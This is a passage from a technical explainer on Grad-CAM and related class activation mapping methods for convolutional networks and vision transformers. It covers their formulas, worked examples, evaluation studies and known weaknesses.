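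$$0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

ReLU keeps the 2 at the top left and replaces the −2 with zero, so the heatmap has a single bright corner.

A network with global average pooling would produce these gradients if its final weights were 0.5·4 = 2 and −1·4 = −4. Its class activation map would be 8 at the top left and −8 at the bottom right, four times the sum above. The logit would be the average of the map's four values, which is 0.

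### Why the last convolutional layer

Later convolutional layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers after them do not preserve position. Grad-CAM therefore usually uses the last convolutional layer as a compromise. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to AlexNet and VGG-16, the maps located a cat less accurately the earlier the layer. In a 200-layer residual network, maps from the last group of blocks located both animals in a photograph of a cat and a dog, but maps from earlier groups did not.

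Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so for an image 224 pixels wide, each value covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Enlarging the map makes it smoother but adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM maps as starting points for outlining objects, and the maps missed some bicycles, probably because the bicycles were too thin for the grid. In another image, the maps marked two people's faces but not their clothes, perhaps because faces are the most distinctive part of a person.

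A finer grid improves localization. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, whose last grid is 7 by 7, with their modified version, whose last grid is 14 by 14. The modified network had a higher classification error (35.0% versus 31.9%) but a lower localization error with five guesses per image (43.0% versus 49.3%).

### What the ReLU hides

Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU because negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. In their ablation study, removing the ReLU raised the localization error, measured on boxes drawn around objects, from 59.65% to 74.98%.

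The clipped map doesn't fully explain the score, though. In the worked example, the logit is 0 because the evidence for and against the class cancels out. If the second feature map were empty, the logit would be 2, but the heatmap would be the same. One remedy is to reverse the sign of the gradients before averaging. The weights in the example become −0.5 and 1, and the map shows only the bottom right corner. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a counterfactual explanation, since removing what is in that region should raise the score.

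Researchers also disagree about where the ReLU belongs. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) treats each value in the summed map as a position's share of the score, and therefore keeps the ReLU after the sum. *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans* (2024) studies some networks whose feature maps can contain negative values. These values can cancel positive ones in the sum and erase useful signal, so the paper applies the ReLU to the feature maps before adding them.

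### How scaling makes weak evidence look strong

To draw a heatmap, software usually divides the map by its largest value, so that value always gets the strongest colour. If the 4 in the worked example were 0.04, the map's peak would be 0.02 instead of 2, but the picture would not change. The colours show only how positions compare within one image, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes for CAM.

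*Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that distinguishes cats from dogs with 99% accuracy, but whose maps for "dog" had higher values for a picture of a cat than for a correctly classified picture of a dog. An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues has a similar implication. They slightly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps still located both animals correctly, although the probability for the dog's class had fallen to about 10⁻²⁰. Selvaraju and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means that a convincing heatmap can accompany a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

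Some implementations first subtract the map's smallest value, which brightens positions with no evidence if the map still has negative values. Without the ReLU, the example's values of 2, 0, 0 and −2 become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the two zeros appear at half brightness. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found that one exceptionally low value can brighten nearly the whole image.

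Using the same scale for several images makes their maps comparable, though readers still need to see the score or probability next to each map. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) divide all the maps in a set by the same number, the 99th percentile of their values, so that a few outliers don't determine the scale. Li and colleagues take the scale from the whole dataset and keep negative values. This made the maps' average level more consistent with the logits on all eight datasets they tried, with average improvements of 11% to 64%.

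### Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM can show that a cat's body supports the class "tiger cat", but not which details matter. Guided Grad-CAM is meant to add those details by enlarging the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map for the same class. The product is dark wherever either map is dark. For "tiger cat", it shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out a dog in the same photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried the deconvnet in place of guided backpropagation, but its maps had more artifacts.

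The product of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation looks more precise than the evidence behind it. Grad-CAM supplies nearly all of the class information, at a resolution of 14 by 14, and guided backpropagation supplies the fine lines. Guided backpropagation would draw many of the same lines for another class, so visible stripes inside the cat's outline don't establish that the network relied on stripes.

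### Evidence from localization

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localization task with networks that had never received boxes during training. For each predicted class, they kept the positions above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right. The results for VGG-16, in percent, were:

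| Method | Localization error, one guess | Localization error, five guesses | Classification error, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient (Simonyan and colleagues) | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 |
| CAM, on the modified network | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 |

Grad-CAM clearly beat the input gradient on the same network. It did slightly better than CAM with one guess but worse with five. Its lead with one guess comes from the unmodified network's better classification. Among the images that each network classified correctly, the box was right for about 62% with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM. Grad-CAM's practical advantage over CAM is that it needs no retraining.

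The task is also a limited test of an explanation. In the ablation study, replacing each derivative with its absolute value lowered the error from 59.65% to 58.19%, although the maps looked slightly worse. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the task hardly tests whether a map can separate two classes.

Box scores also depend on the threshold. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) found that these methods perform significantly worse when researchers choose thresholds and models without using annotated boxes. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) compared CAM with five later methods under a common protocol and found no major improvement over CAM.

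A more direct test is to cover patches of an image and measure how much the score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between these changes and each method's map over 2,510 images, where 1 would mean that both rank all positions in the same order. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest but still weak, at 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. On the question-answering network, the correlations were much higher, at 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 for guided backpropagation.

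### Two studies with people

The first human study tested whether people could tell which class a map explained. Selvaraju and colleagues chose photographs with exactly two labelled categories and made maps for each category. They showed these maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked which category each map explained. There were 90 pairs of image and category, four kinds of map for each, and nine answers per map. Workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM. Adding Grad-CAM to the deconvnet raised accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37%. Grad-CAM clearly helped, but guessing between two categories would give 50%.

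The second study tested whether maps could help people recognize the better of two networks. VGG-16 scored 79.09 on a standard accuracy measure for the photographs, and AlexNet scored 69.20. Selvaraju and colleagues used only images that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not tell the networks apart by their predictions. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked them to rate how reliable the networks seemed relative to each other, from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

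So workers already favoured the better network without Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM increased that preference by about a quarter of a point. With only two networks in the study, VGG-16's maps may also have looked better for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Neither study tested plain Grad-CAM heatmaps, which are now the more familiar form.

### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to find a fault in a network. They fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 images for each from a search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but was only 82% accurate on a test set with balanced numbers of men and women.

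The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%, and in their examples the maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

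Correcting the gender balance removed nearly half of the errors, which supports the diagnosis independently of the maps. But counting errors separately for men and women would probably have revealed the same fault. The experiment also tested only one classifier, whose fault was easy to see in a heatmap because faces and uniforms occupy different parts of the image.

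## Variants of Grad-CAM and maps for contrastive questions

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which discards where the derivatives were positive and where they were negative. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has the value 4 at the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of the logit is 1 at the top left, −1 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, so the same pattern supports the class in one corner and counts against it in the other. The average derivative is 0, so Grad-CAM's heatmap is blank.

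Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this fault and proposed a method that skips the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each value in a feature map by its own derivative:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k g^k \odot A^k \right), \qquad g^k_{ij} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. In the example, this gives 4 at the top left and −4 at the bottom right, and the ReLU keeps the 4.

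Grad-CAM can also go wrong when the average derivative isn't zero. If the derivative at the top left were 3, the average would be 0.5, and Grad-CAM would give both corners the value 2, while HiResCAM would give them 12 and −4. Grad-CAM can't produce this difference because it multiplies the whole feature map by a single weight, which can only scale the map or reverse all its signs at once.

### When the map is exact

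HiResCAM is provably exact if it uses the last convolutional layer and only one fully connected layer follows. The logit is then

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{k,i,j} w^c_{kij} A^k_{ij}$$

The derivative at each position is the weight $w^c_{kij}$, so HiResCAM's products are the terms the network adds up to compute the logit. Before the ReLU, the map's values sum to the logit minus the bias. The guarantee applies to positions in the last layer's grid, not to pixels, because each position depends on a large part of the image.

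In networks that end with global average pooling and one fully connected layer, HiResCAM gives the same heatmap as CAM and Grad-CAM, up to scaling. ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets end this way, so the averaging fault doesn't affect their last convolutional layer. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers, so HiResCAM is only a first-order estimate there. It has the same limits as gradient times input, which is HiResCAM applied to the pixels.

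Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using a ResNet and a DenseNet altered to end in one fully connected layer without pooling. The average distance between Grad-CAM's maps and the locations the network used ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and network. HiResCAM's distance was 0 by construction, because the reference map is the product that HiResCAM computes.

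People would probably have preferred Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's. Draelos and Carin asked 42 online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps, and for most classes the workers judged Grad-CAM's bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines (31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet). Draelos and Carin argue that one should never judge an explanation by such overlap. If a network recognizes trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks. In two chest scans with lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM gave the impression that the network had relied on the heart and the body wall.

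### Other ways to weight the feature maps

Most variants keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum and final ReLU and change only the weights. The last column shows the heatmap for the first example, where the derivatives are 1 and −1.

| Method | Weight of feature map *k* at position (*i*, *j*) | Top left, bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{a,b} g^k_{ab}$ | 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | $\sum_{a,b} \beta^k_{ab}\, \mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ab})$ | 0.4, 0.4 |
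| XGrad-CAM | $\sum_{a,b} \frac{A^k_{ab}}{\sum_{u,v} A^k_{uv}}\, g^k_{ab}$ | 0, 0 |
| LayerCAM | $\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$ | 4, 0 |
| HiResCAM | $g^k_{ij}$ | 4, 0 |

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to stop small patterns from fading. In their example, three feature maps with 80 positions each are active at 15, 4 and 2 positions, and both the value and the derivative are 1 wherever a map is active. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the third map almost disappears, even though it may show a second object of the same class. Grad-CAM++ therefore gives each derivative its own coefficient and ignores negative derivatives. Most implementations compute the coefficient as

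$$\beta^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + g^k_{ij} \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

The three weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer together.

The effect mostly disappears in real networks. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2022) reports that the second term in the denominator is usually small compared with 2, so nearly all the coefficients are close to one half. In the example, derivatives of 0.001 instead of 1 would return the weights to a ratio of about 15 to 4 to 2. The denominator occasionally comes close to zero, however, and across 10,000 images the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000.

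Lerma and Lucas also found errors in the derivation. It starts from one equation per class with a separate unknown for every position, which has infinitely many solutions. It then treats the coefficients as constants when differentiating, although they depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this second error to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x, when the answer is α = x.

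To find the source of Grad-CAM++'s advantage, one experiment multiplied each image by its heatmap and measured the probability the network then assigned to the correct class. On 4,219 images, this probability was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM. Replacing negative derivatives with zero in Grad-CAM was enough to raise it by a factor of 1.16, which is most of the gain.

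However, because Grad-CAM++ ignores negative derivatives, it highlights the bottom right corner in the table as strongly as the top left, even though the bottom right counts against the class. In a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM is exact before the ReLU, and Grad-CAM++ is less exact because it drops every feature map with a negative weight.

XGrad-CAM, whose formula appears in *Cluster-CAM* (2023), weights each feature map by an average of the derivatives that gives more weight to positions where the map is strong. Multiplying this average by the sum of the map's values gives the sum of HiResCAM's products for that map. XGrad-CAM therefore preserves each map's total contribution but can put it in the wrong place. In the example, the total is zero and the heatmap is blank.

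*An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI* (2024) describes LayerCAM, which weights each position by its own derivative if that is positive. Its result differs from HiResCAM's when feature maps have derivatives of opposite sign at the same position. If a second feature map also had the value 4 at the top left, but with a derivative of −1, the two contributions would cancel and HiResCAM would show 0 there, while LayerCAM would still show 4.

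### Score-CAM: forward passes instead of gradients

In *Score-CAM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) object to gradients for two reasons. Gradients can vanish where a function saturates, and a large gradient weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the score. In one example, Grad-CAM gave its highest weight to a feature map that covered an animal's head, but keeping only that region of the image raised the class score less than keeping only the region covered by either of two lower-weighted maps.

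Score-CAM measures the effect of each region directly:

1. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and rescale its values to between 0 and 1, giving a mask $H^k$.
2. Multiply the image *x* by the mask, run the result through the network, and subtract the class score of a baseline image: $d_k = S_c(x \odot H^k) - S_c(x_b)$.
3. Turn these differences into weights with softmax, $w_k = e^{d_k} / \sum_m e^{d_m}$, and form the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU.

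Softmax weights are always positive, so a feature map can't be treated as evidence against the class. The example above has only one feature map, so its weight is 1 and both corners get the value 4, regardless of the masked images' scores.

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16. They masked half the pixels of each image according to the heatmap and measured the average drop, which is the mean percentage fall in the class probability, with any rise counted as zero. Score-CAM's average drop was 31.5%, compared with 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++. But Score-CAM chooses its weights by masking the image and measuring the score, so a similar test favours it. Score-CAM also needs a forward pass for every channel, and in a 2026 comparison it took about eight times as long as Grad-CAM.

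### SVD-Fusion CAM

That comparison comes from Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, who propose a compromise between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Their method arranges a layer's derivatives in a matrix *G* with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes the matrix as a sum of simpler ones, from strongest to weakest:

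$$G = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term combines a spatial pattern $u_i$ with a set of channel weights $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the term's strength. SVD-Fusion CAM keeps only the first one to three terms and multiplies their sum by the feature maps, position by position. Keeping all the terms gives HiResCAM. Grad-CAM corresponds to a single term whose spatial pattern is constant.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues proved that keeping the first *r* terms gives the closest approximation to *G* among matrices of rank *r* or lower, and that Grad-CAM is never closer than the first term alone. These results are an argument against Grad-CAM but not against HiResCAM, which uses *G* itself and has no approximation error, so the evidence for discarding terms is experimental.

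The method also combines maps from two layers. On an 8 by 8 grid, a typical pituitary tumour in their brain scans covers 0.9 of a cell, so no choice of weights can locate it precisely. They recommend adding a layer with a finer grid when the target covers fewer than about four cells.

The method was tested on 859 brain scans with tumours. Lift is the share of the heatmap's brightness that falls inside the tumour, divided by the tumour's share of the image, so a lift of 1 is chance level.

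| Method | Median lift | Brightest point inside the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 2.19 | 25.8% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 23.6% |
| LayerCAM | 1.67 | 30.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.65 | 7.2% |

Nearly all of the gain over HiResCAM in placing the brightest point comes from the second layer. Adding a second layer to a method with one weight per channel made its results worse, so weights that vary by position seem to matter. But the experiment did not add a second layer to HiResCAM, whose weights also vary by position, so it does not show whether the decomposition is needed. XGrad-CAM's poor result may be specific to this network, whose feature maps can contain negative values that bring the sum in XGrad-CAM's denominator close to zero.

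The method's advantage over HiResCAM was smaller on 1,401 ordinary photographs, where objects are much larger. It scored 1.71 in lift, against 1.63 for HiResCAM, and 94.7% for the brightest point, against 91.4%. It takes only 3% longer than Grad-CAM.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues don't report average drop, because a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in it. They don't explain the flaw, but one weakness is that a uniform heatmap can get a perfect score. If the heatmap is multiplied with the image, one that is equally bright everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so the average drop is 0. Masking a fixed share of the pixels, as Wang and colleagues did, removes this problem.

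They also replaced the final classifier's weights with random ones and compared the maps before and after. The rank correlation between the two sets of maps was 0.92 for LayerCAM, 0.68 for Grad-CAM++, 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for HiResCAM. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which ignore negative derivatives, thus depended least on what the classifier had learned. This makes LayerCAM's good score for the brightest point less convincing as evidence about the network.

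### Changing the question

The variants so far all explain why the network predicted a class. AlRegib and Prabhushankar change what is backpropagated so that the same method can answer two more questions. If P is the predicted class and Q is another class, the user can ask "What if not P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?" as well as "Why P?".

For "What if not P?", the method reverses the sign of the derivatives, as Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed. For "Why P, rather than Q?", a method called Contrast-CAM backpropagates a loss between P and Q in place of the logit. With the cross-entropy loss and Q as the label, the loss is $-\log p_Q$, and its gradient with respect to a feature map is

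$$\frac{\partial (-\log p_Q)}{\partial A^k} = \sum_c p_c \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} - \frac{\partial S_Q}{\partial A^k}$$

With only two classes, this simplifies to $p_P$ times the difference between the gradients of the two logits, so evidence that supports both classes equally cancels out.

Suppose a network distinguishes spoonbills from flamingos, two pink birds with differently shaped necks. One feature map has the value 4 at the bird's body, and another has the value 2 at its straight neck. The average derivative of the spoonbill logit is 1 for both maps, while that of the flamingo logit is 1 for the body map and −1 for the neck map. If the logits are the sums of these contributions, they are 6 for the spoonbill and 2 for the flamingo, and the probability of a spoonbill is 0.98.

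| Question | Number to differentiate | Body | Neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why spoonbill? | $S_P$ | 4 | 2 |
| What if not spoonbill? | $-S_P$ | 0 | 0 |
| Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo? | $-\log p_Q$ | 0 | 3.9 |

The contrastive map highlights the neck but not the body. The map for "What if not spoonbill?" is blank because nothing in the image is evidence against a spoonbill.

With more than two classes, the contrastive map answers "Why not Q?" more closely than "Why P, rather than Q?", because the loss contains only the probability of Q, and P affects the gradient only through the probabilities. AlRegib and Prabhushankar's example, a photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat, fits this reading. For "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?", the map highlights the dog's heavy jowls but also the cat, which makes a boxer less likely without making a bullmastiff more likely.

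For "What if the bullmastiff was not in the image?", the map highlights the cat because the patterns found there lower the bullmastiff's logit. AlRegib and Prabhushankar interpret the cat as the region the network would have used without the dog. The calculation doesn't establish this, because finding out what the network would predict without the dog requires removing the dog and running the network again.

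They also applied the three questions to a seismic image of rock layers, using a network with four classes. The map for "Why fault?" highlighted the general area of a fault (a break in the rock), while the map for "Why fault, rather than salt dome?" followed the fault more closely. They also asked why a network had not classified a traffic sign as a stop sign. A person would point out that the letters are missing, but the map highlighted the bottom left corner. They suggest that the network had learned to look for the stop sign's slanted edge there, since none of the other 13 signs has that shape, but they did not test this by changing the corner.

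The evidence for these maps consists mostly of such examples. AlRegib and Prabhushankar write that no metrics exist for counterfactual or contrastive explanations. They report that using contrastive gradients as additional features raised accuracy by 4% on distorted images and by 5.2% on images from a different source than the training data. This shows that the gradients contain useful information, but not that the heatmaps are correct answers to the contrastive questions.

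### VOICE: does disagreement between contrastive maps measure uncertainty?

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *VOICE*, use contrastive maps to estimate how uncertain an explanation is. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and make an ordinary heatmap for the predicted class.
2. Select every class with a probability above 0.00001.
3. Make a contrastive map for each selected class.
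4. Calculate the variance of these maps at each pixel and scale the result to form an uncertainty map.

If the uncertainty map overlaps with the original heatmap, they conclude that the network is uncertain about the same features it relied on. They measure the overlap by dividing the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one highlights. A second measure, the mean of the uncertainty map divided by its standard deviation, is higher when the uncertainty is spread across the image.

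Their theoretical argument divides the variance of a prediction into the variance of the average prediction across masked versions of the image and the variance that remains once the mask is fixed. They argue that existing tests of heatmaps address only the first part and that VOICE estimates the second. But the second part is a variance of predictions, while VOICE calculates a variance of heatmaps, and the paper doesn't derive one from the other.

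The gradient formula for contrastive maps also suggests a different interpretation of their variance. The formula's first term is the same for every Q, so it doesn't affect the variance. Before the ReLU, the variance of the Grad-CAM versions is therefore the variance of the selected classes' own maps. It shows where the evidence for different classes differs, and it can be large even if the network predicts one class with near certainty.

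Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested six networks with four explanation methods on 500 ImageNet images. Overlap was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones in all 20 combinations of a convolutional network and an explanation method. For VGG-16 with Grad-CAM, the average overlap was 0.52 for wrong predictions and 0.39 for correct ones. The measure of spread was also higher for wrong predictions in all 24 combinations of network and method.

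Other results fit the interpretation less well:

- On a Swin Transformer, the overlap was lower for wrong predictions with two of the four methods. For Grad-CAM++, raising the threshold for highlighting a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 or more reversed this. Prabhushankar and AlRegib blame the enlargement of a 7 by 7 grid, but ResNet-18 and DenseNet-169 have the same grid and showed no such problem.
- When they added noise to a photograph of a spoonbill, the overlap for Grad-CAM gradually fell as long as the prediction remained correct, although more noise should increase uncertainty.
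- An image from outside ImageNet had a larger overlap than a familiar one, even though the network classified it correctly.

The paper also doesn't compare VOICE with the highest softmax probability, which can itself predict errors and needs no extra computation. An unsure network usually has more classes above the probability threshold, so VOICE may partly be measuring the network's ordinary confidence, though it takes more computation. The results support VOICE as a sign that a prediction may be wrong, but they don't establish that it measures the uncertainty of the explanation.

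## Grad-CAM on vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to one has to choose something to take their place.

### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a standard model, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, which gives 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. The model adds a code for the patch's position to each token and puts an extra token at the front. This class token, usually written CLS, starts out the same for every image.

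The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. As Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, describe, each block has two steps:

1. Attention mixes the tokens. The block computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares token *i*'s query with every token's key, turns the results into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to add up the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left( \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} \right)$$

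2. A small feed-forward network processes each token separately.

Here *d* is the length of a query. ViT-B/16 runs 12 of these calculations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. The block adds each step's result to that step's input tokens, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last block, a linear classifier computes the logits from the class token alone.

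A picture of the attention weights can mislead, a problem that *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) also describes. Suppose the class token's attention weights in the last block are 0.6 for patch A, 0.3 for patch B and 0.1 for itself, and that their value vectors would add −1, 4 and 0 to a logit at a weight of 1. Attention then adds 0.6·(−1) + 0.3·4 = 0.6 to the logit. Patch A has twice the attention weight of patch B but lowers the logit.

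### Candidates for the feature map

The last feature maps of a convolutional network have a spatial layout, and all their values feed the classifier. In a ViT, the patch tokens have the layout, but only the class token feeds the classifier. Wall and colleagues list six sets of values in each block that could stand in for feature maps:

| Location in the block | Do its patch entries affect the logit in the last block? |
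|---|---|
| Normalized tokens before attention | Yes |
| Attention matrix | Only the class token's row |
| Output of each head | No |
| Normalized tokens before the feed-forward network | No |
| Output of the feed-forward network | No |
| Residual stream after the block | No |

The second column shows why maps from the final layer can be nearly blank. After the last attention step copies information from the patches into the class token, the model doesn't use the patch tokens again. Changing patch B's token after that point doesn't change the logit, so the logit's derivative with respect to that token is zero. If Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the patches, every channel gets a weight of zero. The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam avoids this by using the normalized tokens before that attention step, the last point where patch tokens still affect the prediction.

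After choosing a block and a location, the user has to choose the weights, either by averaging the derivatives over the patch tokens, as in the original method, or by taking the class token's derivatives. For the attention matrix and the head outputs, the user also has to decide how to combine the heads. If a patch scores 2 in one head and −2 in another, adding the scores before the ReLU gives 0, and adding them afterwards gives 2. Finally, the user drops the class token and arranges the 196 remaining scores in a 14 by 14 grid. This assumes that each token still describes mainly its own patch, although up to 12 rounds of attention have mixed in information from the others.

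Six locations with two kinds of weights, plus the raw attention weights, give 13 maps per block and 156 for ViT-B/16, before any choice about heads. Wall and colleagues put the number at "well over 100" and drew many of the maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the final one. The image, class and network were the same throughout, so a researcher who picks the best-looking map can make almost any network appear to rely on the right object.

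This problem is less severe in Swin and other hierarchical designs, which have no class token and end in a grid of features, so Grad-CAM can be applied more directly. Models that combine images and text add further choices. In BLIP, which can judge whether a caption fits an image, each word of the caption has its own attention weights over the patches. For the caption "A dog on a white bed", Wall and colleagues found that the map changed substantially with both the word and the layer.

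### An audit of 175 papers

Wall and colleagues also checked whether researchers say which map they used. On 17 April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers published since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept about 550 candidates from three open collections (the Computer Vision Foundation's archive, the NeurIPS proceedings and the journal *IEEE Access*). They screened these by hand and read all 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer.

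| Source given for the method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| A justification, or earlier work that adapted Grad-CAM to transformers | 26 | 15% |
| Such earlier work, but without saying that they used its method | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam library | 17 | 10% |
| None | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own adaptation and 13 adopted an existing one, including eight that used the method from a 2021 paper on an image-text model called ALBEF. Of all 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations, but 23 built them into a larger system, for example to choose which patches to mask. In such a system, an unreported choice can change the results as well as the maps.

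The sample leaves out most journals, many conferences and part of 2026. Wall and colleagues also added earlier papers whose adaptations the surveyed papers relied on, which probably raises the share of well-documented ones. But they also counted Swin and networks that mix convolution with attention, where citing only the original Grad-CAM paper is less of an omission. Classifying the papers took judgment, and some authors may have documented their choices in code. The audit measured how well papers describe their maps and did not test whether the maps are faithful.

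### Methods made for transformers

The simplest way to improve on raw attention is to multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the class score with respect to that weight. In the example with two patches, the derivatives are −1 and 4, so the products are −0.6 and 1.2, and removing negative values leaves only patch B. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists several such methods, including Grad-SAM, which weights attention maps by class gradients.

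Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, replaced the attention weight in this product with a relevance score and combined all the blocks. They compute relevance with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among each layer's units in turn. For block *b*, with attention gradient ∇A and relevance R, they compute

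$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \nabla A_h^{(b)} \odot R_h^{(b)} \right)^+, \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

The sum averages over the *H* heads, the plus sign removes negative values, and the identity matrix *I* accounts for the part of each token that skips attention. Multiplying the matrices traces relevance through all *B* blocks. The class token's row of *C*, without the entry for the class token itself, becomes the heatmap.

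Ordinary LRP is numerically unstable at skip connections. If a block adds 100 and −99 to get 1, dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion gives them relevances of 100 and −99, and these values can grow from layer to layer. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two relevances by their absolute size, which gives about 0.5 each and keeps the total at 1.

An older method, attention rollout, uses the same formula with plain attention weights in place of the product. It uses no gradients and gives the same map for every class, so it can't explain why a network chose one class over another.

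AttnLRP extends relevance propagation to every operation inside attention. It gives half of the relevance of an attention output to the attention weights and half to the values (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026, *Does Explainability Transfer?*). It then treats softmax as a linear function near the current input to pass relevance back to the comparisons between queries and keys, and splits that relevance equally between the queries and keys. These rules fit standard attention but not the altered forms in newer transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that when attention-aware LRP was applied to five hierarchical networks without rules for the steps that reduce resolution, relevance fell to exactly zero in four of them and more than tripled in the fifth.

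Grad-ECLIP explains CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. CLIP turns each into a list of numbers and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, use the attention values as the feature map, because these are what the class token adds up. The score for patch *i* is

$$H_i = \lambda_i \sum_c w_c v_{ic}$$

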